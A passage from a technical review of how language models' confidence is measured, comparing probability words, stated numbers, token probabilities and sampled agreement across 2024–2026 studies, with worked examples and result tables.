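Every method so far assigns one number to each word or sentence. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, argued that this loses information, because a person who says "high confidence" usually has a range in mind, perhaps 80 to 100%, and different people have different ranges. The low agreement among the 94 people surveyed by Belem and colleagues illustrates the differences between people.

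Wang, Lam and colleagues therefore gave each phrase a beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters. Their example for "maybe" is Beta(2, 2), which has the formula

$$f(x) = 6x(1-x)$$

The curve peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. The area under it between two points shows how much of the meaning of "maybe" lies between them. To calculate expected calibration error, the method doesn't put an answer marked "maybe" into a single group but splits it across all the groups in proportion to that area. With five groups of equal width, the shares are:

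| Confidence group | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of one "maybe" answer | 10.4% | 24.8% | 29.6% | 24.8% | 10.4% |

A conversion table with "maybe" at 0.5 would put the whole answer in the middle group. If the table had 0.61 instead, the answer would jump to the next group and could change the result. Splitting the answer makes such jumps impossible, and the error estimate depends less on the number of groups. (Wang, Lam and colleagues used 100.)

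They first applied the method to people, fitting the curves to a survey of radiologists and then analysing 2,662 pairs of X-ray and CT reports. For language models they tried three sources of curves: a survey of the public, a new curve the model generated for each answer, and a fixed list of 12 phrases with curves written by GPT-4o. The fixed list gave the best calibration, meaning that its numbers came closest to how often the answers were right. This doesn't show that GPT-4o's curve for "likely" matches what readers take the word to mean.

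Most of the later studies described here went back from distributions to single values, which are easier to compare with a stated number or a token probability. A distribution better reflects how people use probability words, but researchers must define how to measure the gap between it and a single number such as 0.72.

### From a number to a word and back

A model's reading of probability words should at least be stable if it is to serve as a conversion table. Petridis and colleagues tested this in August 2026 by having a model convert numbers to words and back. They drew a random whole number between 0 and 100, told the model it was a probability, and asked for the single word or short phrase that described it best. In a separate query that didn't include the original number, they gave the model its own phrase and asked what probability it represented.

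Suppose the number is 63 and the model answers "likely". In the second query, it gives 75 as the number for "likely". The error is |63 − 75| = 12.

The team drew 30 numbers for each of the 19 models and made the whole trip five times per number, for 150 trips per model. Some numbers came up more than once, so only 26 were different. A model's score is its mean error over the 150 trips.

**The constant answer.** Imagine a model that ignores the number and always ends up at 50. The distance between 50 and a random number *X* from 0 to 100 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50, so it averages 25:

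$$E|X-50| = \frac{1}{100}\int_0^{100}|x-50|\,dx = \frac{2500}{100} = 25$$

Always answering 50 gives an average error of 25, and no other constant does better. Always answering 75, for instance, gives 31.25. A model with a mean error above 25 would have done better by answering 50 every time. Petridis and colleagues considered comparing the models with random guessing, which has an average error of 33.3, but decided against it because always answering 50 has a lower error.

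**The limited vocabulary.** A model that only ever returns a few different numbers can't avoid some error, however consistent it is. Suppose it returns *k* different numbers. The best it can do is to divide the scale into *k* equal parts and always return the middle of the right one. Each part is 100/*k* wide, so the original number is at most 50/*k* away from the middle, and on average half of that:

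$$\text{lowest possible error} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{50}{k} = \frac{25}{k}$$

With four numbers (12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5), the error can't fall below 6.25. With *k* = 1, the formula again gives 25, the error from always giving the same answer. The table shows results for 10 of the 19 models.

| Model | Different numbers returned (*k*) | Lowest possible error (25/*k*) | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
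| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.78 | 5.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.78 | 6.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.79 | 15.02 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.25 | 20.69 |
| Qwen-14B | 8 | 3.12 | 26.31 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.50 | 26.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.08 | 27.71 |

The large models had low errors. GPT-5.5 had the lowest, and GPT-5.4 came closest to the lowest error its vocabulary allowed. Within each family, smaller models seem to have larger errors. The error rose from 4.63 for GPT-5 to 8.98 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.77 for GPT-5.4 nano, and from 7.61 for the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 to 20.69 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

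Four small models did slightly worse than always answering 50, which has an average error of 25 over all possible draws. With only 30 numbers, the actual error of that constant answer could easily have been two or three points higher or lower, so the safe conclusion is that these models did no better than it.

To test whether the final numbers were random, Petridis and colleagues shuffled them 5,000 times for each model and counted how often the shuffled pairs had an error as low as the real ones. The real pairs from Qwen-14B and GPT-5.4 nano did clearly better than the shuffled ones, so these models' final numbers still carried some information about the original ones. The result for Llama 3 8B was borderline, and Mistral-7B's was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

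Errors can arise when a model chooses a phrase for a number or when it interprets that phrase. Gemma 4 8B used about three different phrases in five attempts at the same number, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always chose the same one. GPT-5.4 nano chose phrases about as consistently as most models but then misjudged what they meant.

The lowest possible error is a less reliable guide for erratic models. It counts every number a model returned, even once, so random variation increases *k* and makes the limit look lower than it should. A perfect score would show only that a model is self-consistent. A model that called 63 "almost certain" and then translated "almost certain" back into 63 would have no error, but it would badly mislead its readers.

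### Putting a given probability into words

Turning a number into a word, the first half of the round trip, is also useful on its own. For example, a hospital might want a language model to explain a separate risk calculator's output to patients. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested nine models on this task in July 2026.

Each prompt described a situation, such as a flood forecast or a possible cancer diagnosis, and listed 100 risk estimates from an imaginary prediction model, for example 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. The language model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". Each list of estimates clustered around one of ten probabilities, with one of ten degrees of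 spread. The team repeated everything in six situations and at ten settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are.

The calibration score compares pairs of predictions that received different phrases. A pair counts as correct if the stronger phrase went with the higher value. The score is the share of correct pairs, reduced if the model left some of the seven phrases unused. Random choices would score about 0.5 before this reduction.

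GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and the next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. GPT-5.4 used a single phrase for each probability level and moved up the list in order as the probability rose. Its choices also fitted the ranges that experts have published for the phrases, with an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.24 to 0.41 for most of the other models.

For certainty, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. Nearly all the models kept choosing "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain". The team suspected that the models were struggling to work out the statistics from 100 raw numbers, so they gave them the central value and concentration of the estimates directly. This didn't improve any model's score, which suggests that the models have difficulty choosing the words.

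The certainty task may have been harder than it looks, though. For probabilities near the middle of the scale, the standard deviation of the estimates ranged only from about 0.02 to about 0.07, and many people would call all of these estimates fairly certain. When the team scored the same answers against the variance of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Even so, the results for likelihood and certainty are far enough apart that success with "likely" isn't evidence of success with "certain".

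In both tests the prompt supplies the number or the word, but a model describing its own answer has to choose a word without being given a number. It can therefore interpret "likely" consistently in the tests and still use it differently for its own answers. In the test by Belem and colleagues, GPT-4o's average readings of 14 phrases were within 6 points of people's. But when Duan and colleagues fitted values to such phrases based on how often GPT-4o's own answers to science questions were correct, the value for "very likely" was 0.355, compared with 0.853 in their human table.

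## Measuring the model's numeric confidence

A conversion table turns the model's probability words into numbers, but the comparison also needs a numeric measure of the model's confidence. This can be a number the model states, a token probability, or how often its sampled answers agree. Each measure involves choices that can change the result.

### Asking for a stated number

The prompt has to set a scale and explain its ends. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, used a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 means that the model doesn't believe its answer at all and 10 means that the answer must be true. The model writes the answer and the score in one reply. A program then finds the score and divides it by 10, so an 8 becomes 0.80. For a scale that runs from *l* to *u*, the conversion of a score *c* is

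$$\text{confidence} = \frac{c - l}{u - l}$$

A score of 95 on a scale from 60 to 100 becomes 35/40 = 0.875.

Researchers can also ask for the model's confidence in a separate call. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, collected the answer first and then sent a follow-up asking for a decimal between 0 and 1. They repeated the follow-up with a percentage scale to see whether the wording mattered. A separate call can't influence the answer, but it takes twice as many queries.

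Asking for confidence seems to have little influence. When Zhang and colleagues removed the confidence request from their prompts, accuracy stayed the same. In base models, which have only learned to continue text, the average token probability rose slightly, from 0.57 or 0.60 (depending on the prompt) to 0.62. It didn't change significantly in instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests and are the kind most people use.

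The scale on which a model reports its confidence makes a modest difference. Dai and Wang measured metacognitive efficiency, which is 0 if a model's confidence carries no information about whether its answers are right and 1 if it captures all the information available. All seven models did best on a scale from 0 to 20. GPT-5.2 scored 0.95 on that scale and 0.92 on the usual 0 to 100, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.89 and 0.82. Starting the scale at 60 lowered efficiency, to 0.69 for GPT-5.2, because the models kept choosing numbers near the top instead of using the whole range.

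Other text in the prompt can also change the confidence score. When Zhang and colleagues put a sentence of praise before the question, the average score rose from 8.43 to 8.81 out of 10, while the scores' correlation with token probability fell from 0.27 to 0.13. Criticism and irrelevant remarks, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster, also raised the score. High example scores in the prompt pushed the models towards 8, 9 and 10, and two identical examples made their scores less varied.

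### Reading token probabilities

In a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single letter, so its probability is easy to find. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the first token of its reply: A 0.36, B 0.12, C 0.08 and D 0.04. The remaining 0.40 goes to tokens that aren't answers, such as "The". The raw probability of A is 0.36. To normalise it, researchers divide by the total for the valid letters:

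$$\hat{p}(A) = \frac{0.36}{0.36 + 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.04} = 0.60$$

The normalised figure shows how sure the model is of A compared with the other options. The raw figure also reflects how likely the model was to begin its answer with an option letter. Papers report both under the same name. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that the choice between them changed expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, Mistral 7B on a sentiment task, the same answers had an ECE of 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalised ones.

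A free-text answer isn't chosen from a list of options and may consist of several tokens. Suppose a model generates "Naypyidaw" as three tokens with probabilities 0.80, 0.95 and 0.95. Their product is 0.72, and their geometric mean, the cube root of the product, is 0.90. Kim and Kang use the geometric mean because the product shrinks as answers get longer. They also tried the probability of the first token alone, which is 0.80 here.

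The next step is to rescale the probabilities using held-out questions, which have known answers and aren't part of the test. Suppose 100 held-out answers have token probabilities close to 0.90, and 63 of them are correct. A new answer with a token probability of 0.90 then gets a confidence of 0.63. In practice, researchers fit a curve to all the held-out answers, such as the S-shaped curve of Platt scaling or the rising steps of isotonic regression. A rising curve keeps the answers in the same order, so rescaling can greatly improve ECE but does little for AUROC.

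The held-out questions must resemble the test questions. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, used a fifth of their questions to choose the cutoff above which an answer counted as confident. The best cutoff for the same model varied a lot between question sets.

### Counting contradictions among repeated answers

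For sampled agreement, the researcher puts the question to the model *K* more times and marks each reply that contradicts the original answer. The confidence is

$$\text{sampled agreement} = 1 - \frac{\text{contradicting replies}}{K}$$

Suppose the original answer is Naypyidaw and we sample *K* = 10 more replies. Six say "Naypyidaw", one says "Nay Pyi Taw", one says "a planned city north of Yangon" and two say "Yangon". Only the two "Yangon" replies contradict the answer, so the sampled agreement is 1 − 2/10 = 0.80. A program that looked for identical text would find only six matches and report 0.60, so researchers usually have a second language model judge whether each reply contradicts the original answer.

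The model must choose its tokens with some randomness. If it always picks the most probable token, it will generally give the same reply ten times and appear completely confident in every answer.

Among the published comparisons in Kim and Kang's review, those that used repeated answers drew five or ten. Even ten replies give only a rough measurement. If a model would contradict its answer 20% of the time in the long run, the standard error with ten replies is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) = 0.13, so a measured agreement rate anywhere from 0.6 to 1 would be unsurprising. With 100 replies the standard error drops to 0.04, but generating them takes ten times as much compute.

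A related measure, semantic entropy, groups the replies by meaning and calculates how widely the model's probability spreads across the groups. Its values don't lie on a scale from 0 to 1, so researchers can use it to test whether two signals rank answers in the same order but not whether they express the same level of confidence.

### Stated numbers against token probabilities in 30 models

These procedures give the Naypyidaw answer a stated number of 0.95, a token probability of 0.72, 0.80 or 0.90, and a sampled agreement of 0.80. Disagreements like this are widespread in real models. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared stated numbers with token probabilities in 30 open base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

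The models did eight tasks with fixed options, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, picking the funniest alteration of a film title and answering exam questions. They also did two tasks with free-text answers. The study calls the 0-to-10 score "linguistic confidence", but the models stated it as a number. For the tasks with fixed options, Zhang and colleagues compared this score with the normalised token probability of the chosen option.

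They first averaged both signals for each combination of task, model and prompt. The averages had a correlation of 0.48, which suggests a moderately close relationship. On single answers, the correlation averaged only 0.135, so one signal accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the other (0.135² = 0.018).

Much of the higher figure seems to come from the difference between the two kinds of model. Instruction-tuned models had higher stated numbers and higher token probabilities than base models, and pooling two such groups produces a correlation even if there is none within either group. Among base models, the correlation of the averages was 0.26, and among instruction-tuned models it was −0.005.

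In 2024, Ni and colleagues asked models to add "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer, and also found that these labels matched token probability much more closely on average than on single answers. For ChatGPT on one set of questions, the rank correlation between label and token probability was 0.22 on single answers, but 0.95 when they sorted the answers into ten groups by token probability and compared the group averages. The single-answer figure is the relevant one for a user deciding whether to trust one answer.

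The stated numbers of instruction-tuned models were also less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.287 compared with 0.191 for base models. Token probability was about equally miscalibrated in the instruction-tuned models, with an ECE of about 0.29 compared with 0.13 to 0.14 in base models. A low correlation between the two signals therefore doesn't show which one is wrong.

The distribution of a model's scores best predicted how well they matched its token probabilities. Scores that covered a wider range correlated more strongly with token probability, since identical scores can't rank answers. Qwen3 models, for example, used a narrower range than Qwen2.5 models, and their correlation was 0.22 compared with 0.34. But a wider range also went with larger gaps between the scores and the token probabilities.

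For free-text answers, Zhang and colleagues compared the average score over five replies with semantic entropy. In the instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models, the correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on trivia questions but was at most 0.25, and often close to zero, on questions about a passage of text.

Even a weak signal can be useful. In a small additional test, GPT-4.1 nano answered each question 16 times, and the most common answer was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each answer by the score the model had given it raised accuracy to 78.3%.

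The 30 models are open, and nearly all have 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the exact figures may not hold for the leading commercial models. The study also shows only a correlation between a narrow range of scores and a poor match, and doesn't identify what in a model's training makes the range narrow.

### The same answers under two prompts

To find out whether stated numbers or token probabilities are the better signal, a researcher also has to choose what text comes before the answer when measuring its probability. Kim and Kang showed how much this choice matters in a May 2026 experiment that kept the answers fixed and changed only the prompt before them. They used four sets of questions for each of the five models. The answers came from a prompt that asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct.

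| Signal | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token probability after a bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 |

The stated number has a higher AUROC than the token probability measured after the bare question, but a lower one than the token probability measured after the original prompt. Switching between these prompts changed which measure had the higher AUROC in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only changes too large to be noise. The average ECE of token probability is almost identical for the two prompts because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. Token probabilities are mostly low after the bare question and high after the original prompt, so which prompt gives the lower ECE depends on how often the model is right. Switching prompts also changed which measure had the lower ECE in 8 combinations.

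Most of the difference came from the instructions in the prompt. Telling the model to give only a short guess raised the AUROC of token probability from 0.549 to 0.722, even though the prompt still didn't mention confidence. This is probably because a chat model tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so the probability that it writes just "Naypyidaw" depends on its style as well as its uncertainty. When the questions were multiple-choice and both prompts asked for a letter, the choice of prompt never changed which measure had the best AUROC.

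Rescaling doesn't solve the problem, because a curve fitted under one prompt doesn't work under the other. Kim and Kang measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), where lower is better. The score was 0.196 with a curve fitted on the bare-question probabilities. With a curve from the original prompt, it was 0.124 higher, or about 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by giving every answer a confidence of 0.5.

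When the aim is to judge the model's own answers, Kim and Kang recommend measuring the probability under the same prompt that produced those answers. They also advise publishing the full prompt, because two prompts can lead to different conclusions even when neither mentions confidence.

Stated numbers have similar weaknesses. Kim and Kang inserted answers they had chosen and had the model write only the probability. On trivia questions, the model gave the main accepted form of a correct answer 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form. It gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from a different model, and in 22% of pairs it assigned higher confidence to the wrong answer.

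### Confidence far above accuracy on hard questions

Karmakar and Chatterjee's reliability audit, also from May 2026, shows how large the gap can become when the questions are too hard for the model. They tested small open models on five benchmarks with five versions of each prompt and 500 questions per combination. The hardest benchmark was MMLU-Pro, an exam with up to ten options per question. The main results cover five instruction-tuned models:

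| Model | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | ECE of token probability | ECE of stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

The average stated number was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the average token probability for the same answers. When a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the first and last columns gives an average stated number of roughly 85% for Llama and 98% for Mistral. Llama's token probabilities, however, were nearly right.

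With a percentage scale, the stated numbers still exceeded both accuracy and token probability in every model. On the four easier benchmarks, though, their ECE was sometimes lower than that of token probability and sometimes higher. The models seem to state high confidence almost regardless of difficulty, which adds little calibration error when they are usually right. A test with only easy questions could therefore miss the overconfidence.

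### Saturated scores

A model's stated confidence numbers can cluster heavily near the top of the scale, a pattern called saturation. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small models 524 trivia questions with a plain request for a confidence percentage. On average, 91.7% of the stated numbers were 95 or higher, and two models never gave a number below 50.

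Rescaling can lower "95%" to the share of those answers that are correct, which fixes the average level. But it can't separate correct answers from wrong ones that have the same number, as in the earlier example of a model that gave 59% confidence to every answer. The AUROC in Cacioli's models ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, and all of the separation came from the few answers below the top confidence level.

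Token probability explained little of the remaining variation in the stated numbers (a median of 6% in held-out tests), but it may still be a useful replacement for them. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that the entropy of token probabilities from a single answer separates right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence does.

Saturation is milder in larger models. In Dai and Wang's six main models, which include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of all stated numbers, yet the AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.88. The rarer, lower scores evidently go to answers that are more likely to be wrong. Reasoning doesn't prevent saturation. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten replies to each of a large set of maths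 questions from three open reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the stated numbers were below 0.5, and the numbers clustered near the top even for wrong answers.

A simple check is to plot the stated numbers before calculating any metrics. If nearly all of them are the same, ECE and correlation give little information about how the model judges individual answers.

### Missing and unreadable numbers

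Some replies contain no usable number. Karmakar and Chatterjee's program accepted forms such as "75%", "0.75" and "75 out of 100" and discarded everything else. With one version of the prompt, it found a number in only 0.2% of Mistral 7B's replies on a sentiment task and 0.6% on a news task. With most other versions, it found one in at least 80% of replies. An average over all prompts would have hidden this failure, so Karmakar and Chatterjee report the share of readable replies for each combination of model, task and prompt, and leave out combinations below 80%.

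Dropping replies that lack a readable number can also bias the results. In Cacioli's study, 18.8% of correct answers lacked one, compared with 10.1% of wrong answers. If 700 of 1,000 answers were correct, dropping unreadable ones at those rates would leave 568 correct and 270 wrong, and accuracy would appear to be 68% instead of 70%. This makes the models look slightly more overconfident than they are.

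A readable rating doesn't prove that the model did the task. When Cacioli also had the models choose from ten confidence phrases, accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models, though nearly all of their ratings were readable. The prompt may have confused the models by asking about "the answer above" before they had given one.

The usual obstacle to using token probabilities is that many commercial services don't reveal them, which leaves only stated numbers and repeated answers. Some software returns only the most likely tokens, which may not include every valid answer letter. Karmakar and Chatterjee requested the top 200 tokens and still found every letter for only 78.6% of the MMLU-Pro questions, although the missing letters had almost no probability. A service that returned only a few tokens would miss more letters.

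### Reasoning before the answer

Token probabilities are harder to interpret when models write out their reasoning before answering, partly because the probability can be read at the wrong token. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked models to think step by step on ARC-Challenge, a science exam, and scored the first character of each reply, which was often the start of a word such as "Let" or "The". Average measured accuracy fell from 80% to 14%, then returned to 81% when they had the models write one final letter after the reasoning. The probability of that first character would also have been meaningless as a measure of confidence in the answer.

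Reading the probability at the final answer has a different drawback: the model has usually settled on that answer by then. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of three open models after each sentence, made the model answer immediately and recorded the probability of the answer. They kept only the cases in which reasoning had clearly changed the outcome. The probability typically jumped in a single sentence, on average nearer the middle of the reasoning than the end. The jump often came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4 26B, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

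After the jump, the probability of the final answer stayed high, even in passages where the model wrote that it was checking its work or had doubts. To test whether the text after the jump mattered, Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers in it. gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 95% of cases, compared with 61% when they altered the same share of numbers before the jump.

When a model reasons before answering, the token probability of its final answer shows how firmly that answer follows from the reasoning already written. It is a poor guide to whether the model would reach the same answer if it reasoned through the problem again. Suppose a model works through a maths problem ten times and gets 42 six times and 36 four times. Each final answer could have a token probability of 0.99, while the sampled agreement for 42 is 0.6. To measure this uncertainty, the researcher has to repeat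 the whole reasoning each time, because repeating only the last line would give the same answer almost every time.

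## Comparing words with stated numbers for the same answer

To find out whether a model's probability words match its stated numbers, researchers need both for the same answer. If they ask for the capital of Myanmar once to get a word and again to get a number, the model may answer Naypyidaw one time and Yangon the other, and the word and the number would then describe different answers.

### A paired test

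1. Put the question to the model once and keep the answer, for example "It is likely Naypyidaw." Remove the hedge so that only "Naypyidaw" remains. If "likely" stayed in, the model could later translate it into a number without judging the answer again.
2. In a new conversation, show the question with this answer and ask for a probability word, either from a list or in a free sentence.
3. In another new conversation, show the same question and answer and ask for a number from 0 to 100.
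4. Do this for several hundred questions, convert the words to numbers with a table, and calculate the rank correlation and the average gap.

Asking for the word and the number in separate conversations prevents the model from copying one report into the other. Some users will ask for both in one conversation, so that case is worth testing too, with the word first for half of the answers and the number first for the rest. If the two reports match much better there than in separate conversations, the model is probably adjusting the second to fit the first. When the prompt gives the model a list of phrases to choose from, reversing the list for half of the answers guards against a preference for one end of it.

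Both prompts should also present the answer in the same way. Chat models receive text in turns labelled as the model's or the user's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models the answer options of exam questions one at a time, either as the model's own reply or as the user's suggestion. On average, the models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own reply. The increase was 0.181 when they gave percentages and 0.268 when they chose from seven phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high".

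A test that presented the answer as the model's own in one prompt and as the user's in the other would mix the effect of whose answer it is with the difference between words and numbers. Even when both prompts present the answer the same way, the choice of presentation affects the result. Presenting the answer as the model's own raised worded confidence by 0.22 more than the percentages in Qwen3 4B, while in Gemma 3 27B it raised the percentages by 0.12 more than the words.

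Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing the correlation and the gap together with each signal's calibration.

### The gap in the invented table

In the invented table of 200 answers from the start of the report, the stated numbers were on average 0.148 higher than the conversion values. Each word contributes its own gap multiplied by its share of the answers:

| Probability word | Share of answers | Stated number | Conversion value | Gap | Contribution |
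|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 40% | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| "Likely" | 40% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.080 |
| "Possible" | 20% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| All answers | 100% | 0.888 | 0.74 | | 0.148 |

"Possible" has the widest gap between the word and the stated number. It accounts for 41% of the total gap, although it appears in only a fifth of the answers. "Likely" contributes slightly more because the model uses it twice as often. "Almost certain" adds almost nothing, so a model that rarely hedged would seem to have matching words and numbers even if its cautious words didn't match its numbers at all.

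The total gap also depends on the conversion table. With the values that Duan and colleagues pooled from human surveys (0.92, 0.655 and 0.464), it rises to 0.165, and "possible" accounts for only 29% of the gap.

### Ten phrases against a 0–100 rating

In June 2026, Kumaran published a comparison of this kind on four models that answered without reasoning first: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. The models answered SimpleQA questions rewritten as multiple choice with four options, and ten-option questions from the science subjects of MMLU-Pro. Each model answered 2,000 SimpleQA questions and 500 MMLU-Pro questions, except Qwen, which answered only 500 SimpleQA questions.

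Each model first chose an option. In a separate call, it saw the question and its answer again and picked one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In another call, it gave a whole number from 0 to 100. The third measure of confidence was the token probability of the chosen option, rescaled on held-out questions.

Like the ten-phrase prompt described earlier, this one printed a numeric range beside each phrase, such as 0.8–0.9 for "Highly likely". Kumaran counted each phrase as the midpoint of its range. The number prompt also linked numbers to words, describing 70 as "moderately confident". A consistent model that wrote 85 in one call would pick "Highly likely" in the other. Because both prompts linked words to numbers, they made agreement easier, so a mismatch is stronger evidence of inconsistency.

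The table shows Spearman's rank correlation for each pair of signals.

| Questions | Model | Phrase and number | Phrase and token probability | Number and token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 31B | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen 3 235B | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | 0.03 | 0.17 | −0.11 |
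| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 31B | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 235B | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

The phrases and numbers agreed only loosely, with correlations from 0.03 to 0.51, even though both described the same answer and the prompt specified how to convert between them. In two of the eight combinations of model and question set, the phrases tracked token probability more closely than they tracked the model's own numbers.

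The two lowest correlations need some care. Gemma 4's correlation of 0.09 on MMLU-Pro means little because its number was exactly 100 in 292 of 296 readable replies (98.6%), so the numbers could hardly rank the answers. Many answers also had no readable number. Of the 500 questions, Gemma 4 gave one for 296 and Gemma 3 for 307. Gemma 4 got 49.4% of all 500 questions right but 60% of those with a readable number, which implies that it got only about a third of the others right. The comparison therefore leaves out many of the questions that were hard for Gemma 4.

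A lack of variation in the stated numbers doesn't explain Gemma 3's correlation of 0.03, and its phrases and numbers also seem to have differed widely in average confidence. On MMLU-Pro, where its accuracy was about 29%, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.087 for its phrases and 0.318 for its numbers. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so the phrases averaged at most 0.38. If the numbers were too high throughout, they averaged about 0.61, at least 0.23 above the phrases.

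### Standing by an answer

Kumaran's second finding is about what the two reports predict. In a final call, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to an imaginary user or abstain, which would replace it with "I don't know". The earlier calls hadn't mentioned this choice. Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs for each signal, one for how well it separated right answers from wrong ones and the other for how well it separated answers the model chose to show from those it withheld. The table gives both for SimpleQA.

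| Model | Phrases: right or wrong | Phrases: stand by or withdraw | Numbers: right or wrong | Numbers: stand by or withdraw | Token probability: right or wrong | Token probability: stand by or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
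| Qwen 3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Across both question sets, the phrases predicted the model's later choice better than they predicted correctness in all eight combinations, with a median difference of 0.13. The stated numbers did so in six, with a median difference of 0.20 excluding the saturated Gemma 4 case. For token probability, the median difference was only 0.02, though it was larger for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA.

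The phrases and numbers also contributed different information about the models' choices, which they would not do if they expressed the same judgement. Kumaran calculated how much of the variation in the choices the three signals explained together, and how much of that came from each signal alone. On SimpleQA, Qwen's numbers alone accounted for 64% and its phrases for 1%, while Gemma 4's phrases accounted for 59% and its numbers for 3%.

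#### Removing what token probability accounts for

Reported confidence can predict a model's choice to answer or abstain better than it predicts correctness. This doesn't prove that the reports contain anything besides an estimate of being right. Suppose a model's confidence is purely such an estimate, and the model abstains whenever its confidence falls below 0.6. The confidence then predicts the choice perfectly but predicts correctness imperfectly, because some answers given with 0.8 confidence are wrong.

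To test this, Kumaran fitted a straight line that predicts the phrase's numeric value from token probability, then subtracted the prediction from the actual value. If the line predicts 0.75 for an answer and the model chose "Almost certain" (0.95), the remainder is +0.20. If the phrases were only a noisy estimate of whether the answer was right, and token probability captured that estimate, the remainders would predict nothing.

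The part of the phrases' confidence that token probability didn't account for still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64 over the eight combinations. For correctness the median was 0.49, no better than guessing. In four combinations it was below 0.5, so answers worded more confidently than their token probability would suggest were, if anything, more often wrong. In the reverse test, the part of token probability that the phrases didn't account for still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the choice (0.63). The stated numbers gave broadly similar results to the phrases, except in the two Gemma models on MMLU-Pro, where the original numbers hadn't predicted the choice either.

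The test assumes that token probability is a good stand-in for the model's evidence. Any evidence it missed should show up in the remainders and help predict correctness. The remainders mostly didn't help, so the assumption seems reasonable for these models. The result may partly have a simpler explanation. The model gives both the rating and the choice after looking back at its finished answer, whereas token probability comes from when it was answering. Two judgements made in such similar conditions may agree for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right.

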